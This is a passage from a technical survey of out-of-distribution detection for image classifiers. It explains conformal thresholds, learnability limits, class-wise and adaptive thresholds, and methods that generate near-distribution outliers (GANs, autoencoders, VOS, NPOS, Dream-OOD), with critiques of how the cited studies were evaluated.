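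Bates and colleagues use a more exact version, the conformal p-value. With n calibration inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least S(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the target false positive rate. If x is in-distribution and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the detector flags x when its score is among the top 50 of 1,000, which has a probability of exactly 5% for an in-distribution input.

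This guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and new in-distribution inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. It doesn't depend on the shape of that distribution or the quality of the score. Even random scores would satisfy it, though they would catch only 5% of outliers.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With any one set, the true false positive rate may be above or below the target. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 999 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the rate's standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. But for a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the true rate has a 13.5% chance of being more than double the target.

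A stricter method adjusts the p-values upwards, so that the guarantee holds for the developer's own calibration set with a chosen probability. For 1,000 calibration inputs and a probability of 90%, Bates and colleagues' adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A detector using these values could never flag anything at a target of 0.1%. It would need about 4,600 calibration inputs to do so. The adjustment also raises the p-values of outliers, so the detector misses more of them.

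Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, even when the base rate is unknown. For a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of alarms that are false is then at most q, averaged over calibration sets. But rare outliers still need extreme scores to be flagged. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with q = 10%, the procedure flags an input on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

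### Why the detection rate has no such guarantee

The detection rate depends on the outliers' scores, which in-distribution data give no information about. Unless a detector flags every input, there could be a kind of outlier that it always misses. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) combine several scores and guarantee only the false positive rate because, as they point out, a guarantee for detection requires prior information about the possible outliers.

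A threshold with an acceptable false positive rate can miss most outliers. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) note in *ASAT* that when CIFAR-10 is the training set, thresholds that accept 95% of normal images miss 32% to 91% of the outliers in the OpenOOD benchmark.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect outliers from in-distribution data alone. They consider a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one for training data and one for outliers. Detection is learnable over the collection if some algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest error that its type of detector allows, for every pair, as the training set grows. The error combines mistakes on both kinds of input:

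R = (1 − π)R_in + πR_out.

Detection is provably not learnable over all possible pairs of in-distribution and outlier distributions, except in trivial cases, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a region contains 10% of in-distribution inputs and 50% of outliers. Flagging everything in the region reduces the total error only if more than one input in six is an outlier. A detector can't learn that base rate or the 50% from the training data, however many examples there are.

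Ruling out overlap between in-distribution inputs and outliers isn't enough to make detection learnable either. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap could contain outliers or in-distribution inputs that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for many types of detector with limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the result to detectors of any kind, even if the amount of training data needed may depend on the pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions.

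These results arise from not knowing what the outliers look like, rather than from not knowing the base rate. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. For example, Fang and colleagues (2022) showed that suitable neural networks can learn it if the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^1888 possible 28 × 28 pixel images with 256 shades of grey, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

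A more useful assumption is that every outlier lies more than some known distance r from every possible in-distribution input. A detector can then accept any input within r of a training example and flag everything else. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a general procedure, of which this detector is one case, never accepts an outlier. Adding training data only reduces false alarms, because the accepted regions then cover more of the in-distribution inputs. They also prove that detection is learnable if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

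The distance assumption suits far-OOD inputs better than near-OOD ones. In d dimensions, halving r can multiply the number of training examples needed to cover the same region by about 2^d, or 1,024 for ten dimensions. Fang and colleagues warn that near-OOD detection may not be learnable where the distributions overlap. Developers also cannot use in-distribution data alone to verify the distance, so the detection guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption.

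### A separate threshold for each class

A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates for different classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) give each class its own threshold in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The classifier assigns an input to a class, and the detector compares the input's score with that class's threshold. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs assigned to the class.

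The table shows the lowest and highest per-class false positive rates for a score based on the highest logit. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Training set | Classes | One threshold | Class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% |

When the detector was instead a one-class support vector machine, a single threshold flagged 99.2% of the inputs in one traffic-sign class. Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced the highest rate in any class to 6.7%.

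The class-wise rates are so uniform that Guarrera and colleagues probably set and checked the thresholds on the same images. With 1,000 calibration images per class, the rates on new images would typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. The improvement over a single threshold is still far too large to be due to chance.

Using class-wise thresholds sometimes increases the share of outliers missed. Averaged over the outlier datasets, the share missed by the highest-logit score rose from 39% to 42% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 57% to 65% for the ImageNet classifier. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it fell from 73% to 71%.

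Class-wise thresholds help most when the mixture of classes changes after deployment. If every in-distribution input came from the CIFAR-10 class that a single threshold flags most often, that threshold would flag 8.8% of them instead of the intended 5%. An attacker could exploit this by submitting many inputs from such a class. Class-wise thresholds keep the overall rate near 5% as long as only the class proportions change and the classifier is accurate. If the classifier makes many mistakes, a new mixture of true classes also changes the mixture of inputs assigned to each class.

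Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes are a problem. The conformal formula requires at least 19 calibration inputs per class for a target of 5%, and at least 999 for a target of 0.1%. With 1,000 classes, the 0.1% target would require at least 999,000 calibration inputs.

### Thresholds that change after deployment

Once a detector is in use, people can label some of the inputs it receives, which provides the missing information about outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to keep the share of missed outliers below 5%. (The "false positives" in their title are outliers that the detector accepts as normal.)

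An expert labels every flagged input and, in their experiments, a random 20% of accepted ones. Each outlier found among the accepted inputs counts five times, to make up for those that nobody checked. The system estimates the share of outliers missed at each possible threshold and adds a safety margin ψ, which shrinks as it collects more labelled outliers. It then chooses the highest threshold τ that satisfies

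estimated miss rate(τ) + ψ ≤ 5%.

At first the margin ψ is too large for any threshold to qualify, so the expert labels everything. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the true miss rate stays within the limit with a chosen probability, provided that the distributions don't change. Their experiments used a smaller margin than the proven one, which was too cautious in practice.

The initial wait depends strongly on how common outliers are. In simulations, the system needed an average of 1,770 inputs to find a usable threshold when 20% were outliers, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 outliers. With one outlier per 1,000 inputs, an expert might therefore have to label about 354,000 inputs before the detector could accept any by itself.

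A guaranteed detection rate can also mean many false alarms. For the simulated scores, even the ideal threshold for catching 95% of outliers flags about 11% of in-distribution inputs. Yamada and colleagues' system, ASAT, updates the score as well as the threshold to reduce false alarms. It periodically trains a small network on the classifier's internal features, using the original in-distribution data and the outliers labelled so far, then chooses a threshold much as before.

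In tests with CIFAR-10 as the training set and 20% outliers, ASAT at first accepted fewer normal images than a system that updated only the threshold, because it needed a wider safety margin, but it later accepted more. When both started with a common score based on the classifier's logits, ASAT eventually improved the share of normal images accepted by more than 40%, while keeping the miss rate below 5%. But checking accepted inputs takes a lot of expert work. With 20% outliers, even a perfect detector would send 36% of all inputs to an expert.

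Both systems can temporarily miss more than the permitted 5% of outliers when the type of outlier changes. Yamada and colleagues switched the type halfway through a stream of 100,000 inputs. The miss rate exceeded the limit after a switch from far to near outliers, but not after the reverse. After a switch from scene photographs to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT at first missed more outliers than the threshold-only system because its score had specialised in scene photographs, but it soon recovered.

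Using only recent labels speeds up recovery, but fewer labels mean a wider safety margin, which causes more false alarms. Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried discarding all labels and starting again when the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeded 5%. This stops the misses once the system detects the change, but the expert then has to label everything until a new threshold qualifies.

ASAT's proof assumes that human labels are correct and that distributions don't change, and it covers a more cautious version than the one tested. ASAT estimates its false positive rate from the original in-distribution data, so if new lighting or image noise changes the in-distribution inputs, it could cause many more false alarms without changing that estimate.

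## Training a generative adversarial network to produce near-distribution examples

A detector can learn about real outliers from labels collected after deployment, but those labels arrive slowly. A generator can supply artificial outliers before deployment, and between 2017 and 2021 several research groups tried to build one from a GAN. Newer methods mostly use other generators, but this early work set their goal of generating examples just outside the training distribution, on every side of it.

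### Why nearby outliers are more useful

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), Lee, Lee and colleagues used a small experiment to show the value of outliers close to the training data. They trained a network to separate two classes of points in a plane, each following a normal distribution, and to be unsure about 100 outliers. When the outliers came from a wide square, running from −50 to 50 on each axis, the network remained overconfident right beside the training data. When they came from a smaller square, running from −20 to 20, the network was confident only about the two classes and unsure everywhere else in the wide square.

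The wide square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so only about 16 of its 100 outliers would fall inside the small one. That left the network with too few examples near the data to learn where the classes ended. Lee and colleagues expected more outliers to solve the problem, but the number needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Filling the larger region as densely as the smaller one takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as many points in two dimensions and 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 times as many, in ten dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784.

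### The confidence loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising −log p_y(x), where p_y is the probability it gives to the correct class y. Lee and colleagues add a second term, which pushes its predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes:

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + β E_out[KL(U ‖ p(x))].

E_in is an average over training examples, E_out is an average over outliers, and β sets the weight of the new term. U is the uniform prediction, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the actual prediction is from it:

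KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(U‖P), where U is the uniform distribution and P is the classifier's prediction, is 0 when the prediction is uniform. With ten classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.45 if one class gets 55% and the others 5% each, and 1.85 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. After training, the detector can use the ordinary softmax score, which should now separate outliers from normal inputs more clearly.

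The benefit depends on which outliers the classifier trains on. Lee and colleagues first used real ones. With SVHN house numbers as the training set and CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers, the classifier's detection rate for LSUN, a set of scene photographs not used in training, rose from 46.3% to 100%. They measured all detection rates in their experiments at a false positive rate of 5%. When they swapped the two datasets, the classifier detected 99.8% of house numbers, but its detection rate for LSUN fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in ways that don't help much in recognising an unfamiliar scene.

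### A GAN that aims for the edge of the data

Lee and colleagues wanted outliers that surround the training data, without having to collect any. They changed the usual GAN loss to

β E_G[KL(U ‖ p(x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

E_G is an average over generated examples, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The discriminator learns to raise this total and the generator learns to lower it. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which pulls generated examples towards the training data. The first term is large where the classifier is confident, so lowering it pushes generated examples away from the middle of each class.

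A simplified case shows how the ordinary GAN loss and the extra term balance. Suppose that 90% of the training data lie in a core region, 10% at its edge and none outside. The KL divergence of the classifier's predictions is 1.85 in the core and 0 elsewhere. With an ideal discriminator, an ordinary GAN would place 90% of its examples in the core and 10% at the edge. With the extra term and β = 1, the best mixture is 15% in the core, 85% at the edge and none outside.

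This mixture has a drawback, because some normal inputs also lie at the edge. If these inputs all belong to the same one of ten classes, the classifier's best response to the generated examples is to give that class a probability of only about 19% at the edge. A detector based on the softmax score would then tend to flag unusual but normal inputs.

The loss also gives the generator little guidance outside the edge of the data. An ideal discriminator classifies every example there as artificial, so the GAN loss is the same just outside the data as it is far away. Only an imperfect discriminator, whose output changes gradually with distance, can draw distant examples back.

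The classifier needs the generator's outliers, and the generator needs a classifier that is unsure outside the data, so Lee and colleagues train them together. They repeat three steps, each on a small random batch:

1. Adjust the discriminator to tell training images from generated ones more accurately.
2. Adjust the generator to lower log(1 − D(x)) + β KL(U ‖ p(x)) on its own examples.
3. Adjust the classifier to lower the confidence loss, with newly generated examples as the outliers.

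### Whether the loop converges

Lee and colleagues state that the loop is "guaranteed to converge" because it steadily decreases the objective. That reasoning is wrong because the discriminator's step is meant to increase the objective, and the other two steps can increase it by chance, since each uses only a small batch.

Alternating steps can cycle forever, even in a very simple game. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) uses an example by Goodfellow in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving. Suppose the game starts at (1, 0) and the players take turns making gradient steps, with the first subtracting y from x and the second then adding the new x to y. They move to (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), then repeat the circuit.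 Smaller steps make the circuit longer but bring the players no closer to a stable point. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) studies cycles of this kind.

Convergence can be proved for some min-max problems. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating steps converge quickly near a solution if the objective is shaped like a bowl for one player and a dome for the other. It also found that alternating updates sped up GAN training, although GAN objectives generally lack that shape. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves convergence for some games between neural networks, under conditions on their design, starting values and training. Lee and colleagues' loop was not designed to meet such conditions, and *Mathematical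 Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes GAN training as liable to cycle or to collapse onto a narrow range of outputs.

A training loop that isn't guaranteed to converge can still produce a useful classifier. Lee and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes through the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) applied the method to pictures of road users, but had to redesign both the generator and the discriminator to make training stable.

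### Results and tuning on the test outliers

The table gives Lee and colleagues' detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. The last column shows the rates with an optional term that penalises generated images for resembling one another.

| Training set | Outliers | Ordinary training | Joint training | Joint training with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 92.3% |
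| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 49.1% |

Joint training improved detection in every row and barely changed how accurately the classifiers labelled normal images. It nearly solved the problem for SVHN, where the normal images are house numbers and the outliers are photographs of other things. But when the detector was trained on CIFAR-10, which is more varied, it still missed 60.9% of the LSUN scenes and 74.6% of the house numbers. Adding the diversity term, which spreads out the generated images, improved detection of the scenes but cancelled the whole gain on house numbers.

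The CIFAR-10 gains also started from a weak classifier, with 80.1% accuracy and an AUROC on LSUN of 40.7%, worse than guessing. Joint training detected 25.4% of house numbers, while the plain softmax score detected 32.5% in the same researchers' later paper on the Mahalanobis score, with a different CIFAR-10 classifier and no generator.

Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 images from each test outlier dataset to choose the batch size, the learning rate and β from 126 combinations, then reported the best test result for each method. The classifier never trained on these images, but a developer who doesn't know which outliers will arrive could not choose settings this way, so the detection rates are probably too high. The options for β included 0, which amounts to ordinary training, so the tuned method was also unlikely to do much worse than the baseline.

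Joint training did help in experiments by Nitsch and colleagues, who trained classifiers on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and used ImageNet photographs as outliers. With outliers as the positive class, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve for the softmax score from 86.4% to 94.7% on KITTI and from 81.7% to 90.6% on nuScenes. However, changing the score could help as much as adding the GAN. With normal images as the positive class, joint training raised the KITTI figure from 62.1% to 79.0%. Ordinary training reached 81.3% when the score instead compared the direction of an input's logits with the average for its class. Combining joint training with this score reached 89.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues later got better results by replacing the GAN's images with real outliers.

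### How much of the boundary the examples cover

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pointed out a flaw in the evidence that the GAN finds the edge of the data. Lee and colleagues had shown its examples forming a border around two clusters of points. But they had trained the classifier on outliers from a small square around those clusters before training the GAN. The classifier had therefore already learned where the edge was, and the generator only had to follow it. If such outliers were already available, there would be little need for a generator.

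In a follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained the GAN and the classifier together without this head start. Their data were two patches on opposite sides of a sphere. After much tuning, the generated examples lay close to the data, but they varied little and covered only part of the boundary. A GAN that leaves gaps in three dimensions will probably leave far more around a set of images. The classifier gets no training on the outliers in a gap, so whether it detects them is largely luck.

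The team suspected that the loss doesn't force the generator to cover the whole boundary. This is true just outside the data, where an ideal discriminator gives the generator no guidance. But omitting part of the edge that contains training data would raise the GAN loss, so gaps there suggest imperfect training, such as mode collapse.

Vernekar and colleagues also doubted that a classifier trained to have low confidence at the edge of the data would still have low confidence farther out. Far from the data, a ReLU network behaves like a linear one, so a small difference in how fast two logits grow becomes a large difference between the logits. Suppose a two-class classifier gives each class a 50% probability at the edge, and one logit grows by 0.1 more than the other per unit of distance. Fifty units farther out, the classifier gives that logit's class a 99.3% probability. The probabilities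 would stay at 50% only if both logits grew at exactly the same rate in every direction.

Their remedy is an extra class for outliers. Its logit only has to grow faster than the others, which is much easier to achieve. Lee and colleagues had also tried an extra class, training on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers. It detected none of the LSUN scenes, whereas the confidence loss detected 10.5%. These findings are compatible because a network can put house numbers in their own class without learning anything about other outliers, but it can't do this as easily if the outliers surround the data.

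### Outliers from an autoencoder

Vernekar and colleagues replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder to generate outliers that surround the data. It receives the class label along with the image and learns a probability distribution over the short codes in its middle layer, so that its decoder can turn new codes into new images. The method generates some outliers off the surface formed by the decoder's possible outputs and others on that surface, where the data are sparse.

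The earlier example used a linear autoencoder trained on points along a diagonal. Starting from (2, 2), a step off the diagonal might lead to (2.5, 1.5), and a step along it might lead to (4, 4). Reconstruction error can detect only the first of these outliers.

For an image x, the step off the surface is

x̃ = x + βv,

where v is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to the surface, and β is now a random step size between 0.1 and 1. The method finds these directions from the decoder's derivatives, which show how the output moves when the code changes. With 784 pixels and a code of 8 numbers, there are 776 independent directions to choose from.

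For the outliers along the surface, the method fits a normal distribution to the codes of each class, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then decodes random codes z that satisfy

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = r²,

where r is large enough to enclose 95% of the training codes. These codes form a closed shell around the class, so this part of the boundary has no gaps by design.

The table compares the results with those from joint GAN training and from an ordinary classifier's softmax score. It shows the share of outliers the detector misses when it flags 5% of normal images.

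| Training set | Outliers | Softmax score | Joint GAN training | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, five classes | The other five classes | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

Joint GAN training did worse than the plain softmax score in three of the four tests, so the improvements Lee and colleagues reported did not carry over reliably to these datasets. The autoencoder's outliers brought large gains except in recognising unfamiliar digits. This exception is serious because unfamiliar digits are the kind of near-OOD input the method is meant to catch.

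Vernekar and colleagues tuned their settings on one outlier dataset for each family of experiments. This is more realistic than tuning on every outlier dataset, but the one they used was also a test set. They tested only greyscale images. They acknowledged that covering all 776 directions would take a lot of computation, although a few outliers per image seemed to be enough.

Some of their outliers are also questionable. A step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is a legible digit with faint noise, but the classifier learns to label it an outlier. The false positive rate on clean test images doesn't measure how often such a detector would flag a normal digit from a slightly noisy camera.

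### OMASGAN

Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *OMASGAN*, kept the GAN but added a direct penalty for bunching. Their method needs no class labels. It first trains an ordinary GAN, whose generator G imitates the normal data, and then trains a second generator B to produce boundary examples by minimising

−m(B, G) + μ d(B, G) + ν s(B, z).

Here m measures how much the distributions of B and G differ, so the first term drives B away from the normal data. The distance d from each boundary example to the nearest output of G pulls it back. The weights μ and ν control the balance, and the scattering term s keeps the examples apart. For each pair of random inputs zᵢ and zⱼ, it computes

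‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ / ‖B(zᵢ) − B(zⱼ)‖

and averages over the pairs. If two inputs are 2 units apart and their images are 4 units apart, the ratio is 0.5. If the images are only 0.01 units apart, it is 200. A generator that produced nearly the same image every time would therefore pay an enormous penalty.

The method then retrains the first GAN to avoid the boundary examples and trains a final discriminator to separate those examples from normal images. Bui and colleagues' watchdog is similar, but it uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to define the boundary.

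Dionelis and colleagues treated one of a dataset's ten classes as the outlier and the other nine as normal, and repeated the test for each class. The average AUROC was 0.85 on MNIST, at least 0.24 higher than the other methods they compared, and 0.71 on CIFAR-10, at least 0.07 higher. They chose their settings using normal images only, which avoids the main weakness in Lee and colleagues' evaluation. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.57 for the original GAN, 0.64 after retraining with boundary examples and 0.71 with the final discriminator.

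These figures suggest that the boundary examples contain useful information, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from better coverage, because they compare stages of training, not generators with and without the scattering term. That term discourages examples from bunching together, but it can't guarantee full coverage, because well-separated examples can still leave part of the boundary empty. The claim that the method eliminates mode collapse rests on plots of simple artificial data and on an argument that assumes training succeeds.

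An AUROC of 0.71 is also low for practical use. If the scores of normal images and outliers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 19% of outliers at a false positive rate of 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 43%. In an easier test on CIFAR-10, with one normal class and nine outlier classes, OMASGAN reached 0.85 but did slightly worse than GOAD, which learns to recognise geometric transformations of normal images and needs no generated outliers.

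### Boundary-aware learning

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, generated near-distribution examples in a classifier's internal features instead of as images. They argued that the earlier methods suit only small toy datasets and that joint training harms classification. Lee and colleagues' results don't support the second claim, but boundary-aware learning avoids the risk by leaving the trained classifier unchanged.

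The method trains a separate discriminator D(f; c), which estimates whether the features f are normal for class c. The discriminator learns from several kinds of artificial outlier, beginning with easy ones. To make these, the method draws a random value for each feature between its lowest and highest values in a batch of normal images. Normal features fill only a small part of the space these ranges cover, so most of the random points are outliers. A few may be normal by accident, so the method gives the random examples less weight.

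Harder outliers come from a GAN that learns to imitate the normal features of each class. The method shifts its output f in the direction that makes it look less normal to the discriminator:

f̃ = f − ε sign(∂D(f; c)/∂f),

where ε is a random step size. As the generator improves, these examples start closer to the real features and become harder to recognise. The discriminator also trains on real features paired with the wrong class label, which teaches it where each class ends. For a new input, the final score is

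S(x) = −p₁(x) p₂(x),

where p₁ is the classifier's highest class probability and p₂ is the discriminator's output for that class. An input therefore looks normal only if both networks give it a high value.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, the softmax score missed 41.1% of outliers when it flagged 5% of normal images. Adding a discriminator trained with the ordinary GAN loss reduced this to 17.9%. Adding the wrong labels alone then reduced it to 9.3%, the random features alone to 8.1%, and both together to 5.0%. Most of the improvement came from adding the discriminator, but the extra outliers removed more than two-thirds of the remaining misses.

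Pei and colleagues argue that drawing easy outliers uniformly from a box is better than assuming that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Their evidence weakens as the number of features grows. With two features, the AUROC was 96.5% for uniform sampling and 94.3% for the normal distribution, but with 512 features it was 98.1% for both. With that many features, almost no random points land close to the data, so covering the boundary depends mainly on the GAN, which could again leave parts of it uncovered.

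Boundary-aware learning made more errors on harder pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and house numbers as the outliers, it missed 17.3% of the outliers, compared with 31.2% for Generalized ODIN, the best earlier method in the comparison. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and a different network, it missed 32.6% of the house numbers. In a demonstration with a dog-and-cat classifier, it accepted a picture of macarons as a dog.

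The evaluation has two weaknesses. Pei and colleagues chose the weight for the random features by testing with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, then used that weight in all their main tests, including those on Tiny ImageNet. At least one published result must also be wrong. They report an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.7%, with normal images as the positive class, for the detector that missed 32.6% of the house numbers. They say they used equal numbers of normal images and outliers, but then that many misses would limit the area to about 98.8%.

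## Later ways to generate near-distribution examples

Boundary-aware learning generated outliers as a classifier's internal features rather than as images, but it still needed a GAN to make the hardest ones. From 2022, researchers replaced the GAN, first by sampling outliers in feature space with simple statistics, then by using diffusion models to turn such points into realistic images.

### VOS

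Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, argued that features are easier to sample than images because there are far fewer of them and an ordinary classifier already computes them. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. During training it repeats three steps:

1. For each class, compute the average μ_k of the features of recent training examples, along with a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes.
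2. Draw 10,000 random points from the normal distribution with this average and covariance, and keep only the least likely one as an outlier.
3. Pass the outlier through the classifier's last layer to get its logits, and train the network to tell it from normal examples.

The third step uses the energy of the logits f_k,

E = −log Σₖ exp(f_k),

which is low when at least one logit is high. With three classes, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of −10.0, while three zeros give −1.1. A small extra network φ turns the energy into a probability that the example is normal, p = 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))), and training adds the loss

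L = E_out[−log(1 − p)] + E_in[−log p].

After training, 1 − p serves as the OOD score.

The number of random points controls how close the outliers are to the class average. With two features, the least likely of 10,000 points lies about 4.3 standard deviations from the average, and a typical point lies about 1.2 from it. With 512 features, the distances are about 25.3 and 22.6, so the chosen point is only 12% farther out than a typical one. If the features follow the fitted distribution, a VOS outlier is a rare normal example.

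Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. The network learned 20 kinds of object from the PASCAL VOC dataset, and the outliers were other objects from the COCO dataset. When the detector wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects, VOS missed 47.5% of outliers. The energy score without training on synthetic outliers missed 56.9%, and a detector trained with Lee and colleagues' GAN missed 60.9%. On CIFAR-10, VOS missed about a quarter of outliers with either of two network designs, while the GAN method missed 37.3% with one and 83.7% with the other.

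### NPOS

Like the Mahalanobis score, VOS assumes that features form elliptical clouds, which real features may not do. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, or NPOS (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), uses nearest neighbours instead. It selects the training examples whose k-th nearest neighbour is farthest away, which probably lie at the edge of the data. It then adds random noise to several copies of each one's features and keeps the copy farthest from its own k-th nearest training example. A second loss pulls the features of each class together to make the edges easier to find.

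On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, NPOS missed 5.8% of outliers and VOS missed 19.2%, both starting from the pretrained CLIP model. Some of NPOS's advantage came from the second loss. VOS missed 15.1% when Tao and colleagues added this loss, and NPOS missed 17.9% without it. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS missed 37.9% and VOS with the added loss missed 41.3%, but NPOS did worse on two of the four outlier datasets.

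In theory, NPOS accepts a noisy copy only if its estimated density is below a cutoff, but in practice it takes the farthest copy available, even if every copy lies among normal examples. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on learning new classes over time, points out that NPOS can therefore produce outliers inside the training data.

### Too close and too far

A synthetic outlier that lies too close to the training data is an in-distribution example with the wrong label. Suppose a detector trains on equal numbers of normal and synthetic examples, and one region contains 5% of the normal examples and 20% of the synthetic ones. Four in five training examples there are labeled "OOD", so the detector learns to flag the whole region. This adds 5 percentage points to the false positive rate and catches no real outliers unless some fall there.

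An outlier that is too far away does less damage, but the detector learns almost nothing from it. If the detector already gives an example a 99.9% probability of being OOD, the loss is 0.001, compared with 0.69 for an example at 50%. The correction to the detector's output is also 500 times smaller.

Du and colleagues' tests with different outliers suggest that it is worse for outliers to be too close to the in-distribution data than too far from it. Object detectors first propose many regions that might contain an object, and regions that match no labelled object can serve as outliers. The table shows the AUROC on COCO outliers.

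| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Regions without a labelled object, three ways of choosing them | 63.5% to 77.3% |
| Normal features with fixed noise added | 68.0% |
| Pure random noise | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |

Du and colleagues say the unlabelled regions gave poor results because they resemble normal data. The noisy copies of normal features probably failed for the same reason. Pure noise is easy to recognise, but using it still worked slightly better than using no outliers.

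The width of the noise also matters in NPOS. Tao and colleagues found that moderate widths gave similar results, but a very large width made detection worse. They suggest that the outliers then overlap with normal data. With hundreds of features, however, very wide noise would more often put the outliers too far from the normal data.

### Dream-OOD

An outlier made in feature space passes only through the later layers of a network, so it can't directly train the earlier ones. People also can't look at it to check what it shows. Dream-OOD, introduced in *Dream the Impossible* (2023), turns such outliers into images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model.

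Stable Diffusion first converts a prompt into vectors of numbers. Dream-OOD trains an image encoder so that the features z of each picture lie close to the vector T(y) for the name of its class y, by minimising

−log [exp(T(y)·z/t) / Σ_c exp(T(c)·z/t)],

where t is a constant and c runs over all the classes. It then samples unlikely points around the features of a class, much as NPOS does, and gives them to the diffusion model in place of the class name. A point near "dog" but outside the usual range for dogs should produce a picture that is somewhat like a dog without being one. The classifier then trains on these pictures as outliers.

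Distance in this space only indirectly controls how close a generated image is to the training distribution. The diffusion model may turn an unusual point into an image of an ordinary dog, or into one that looks nothing like a dog.

### SynOOD

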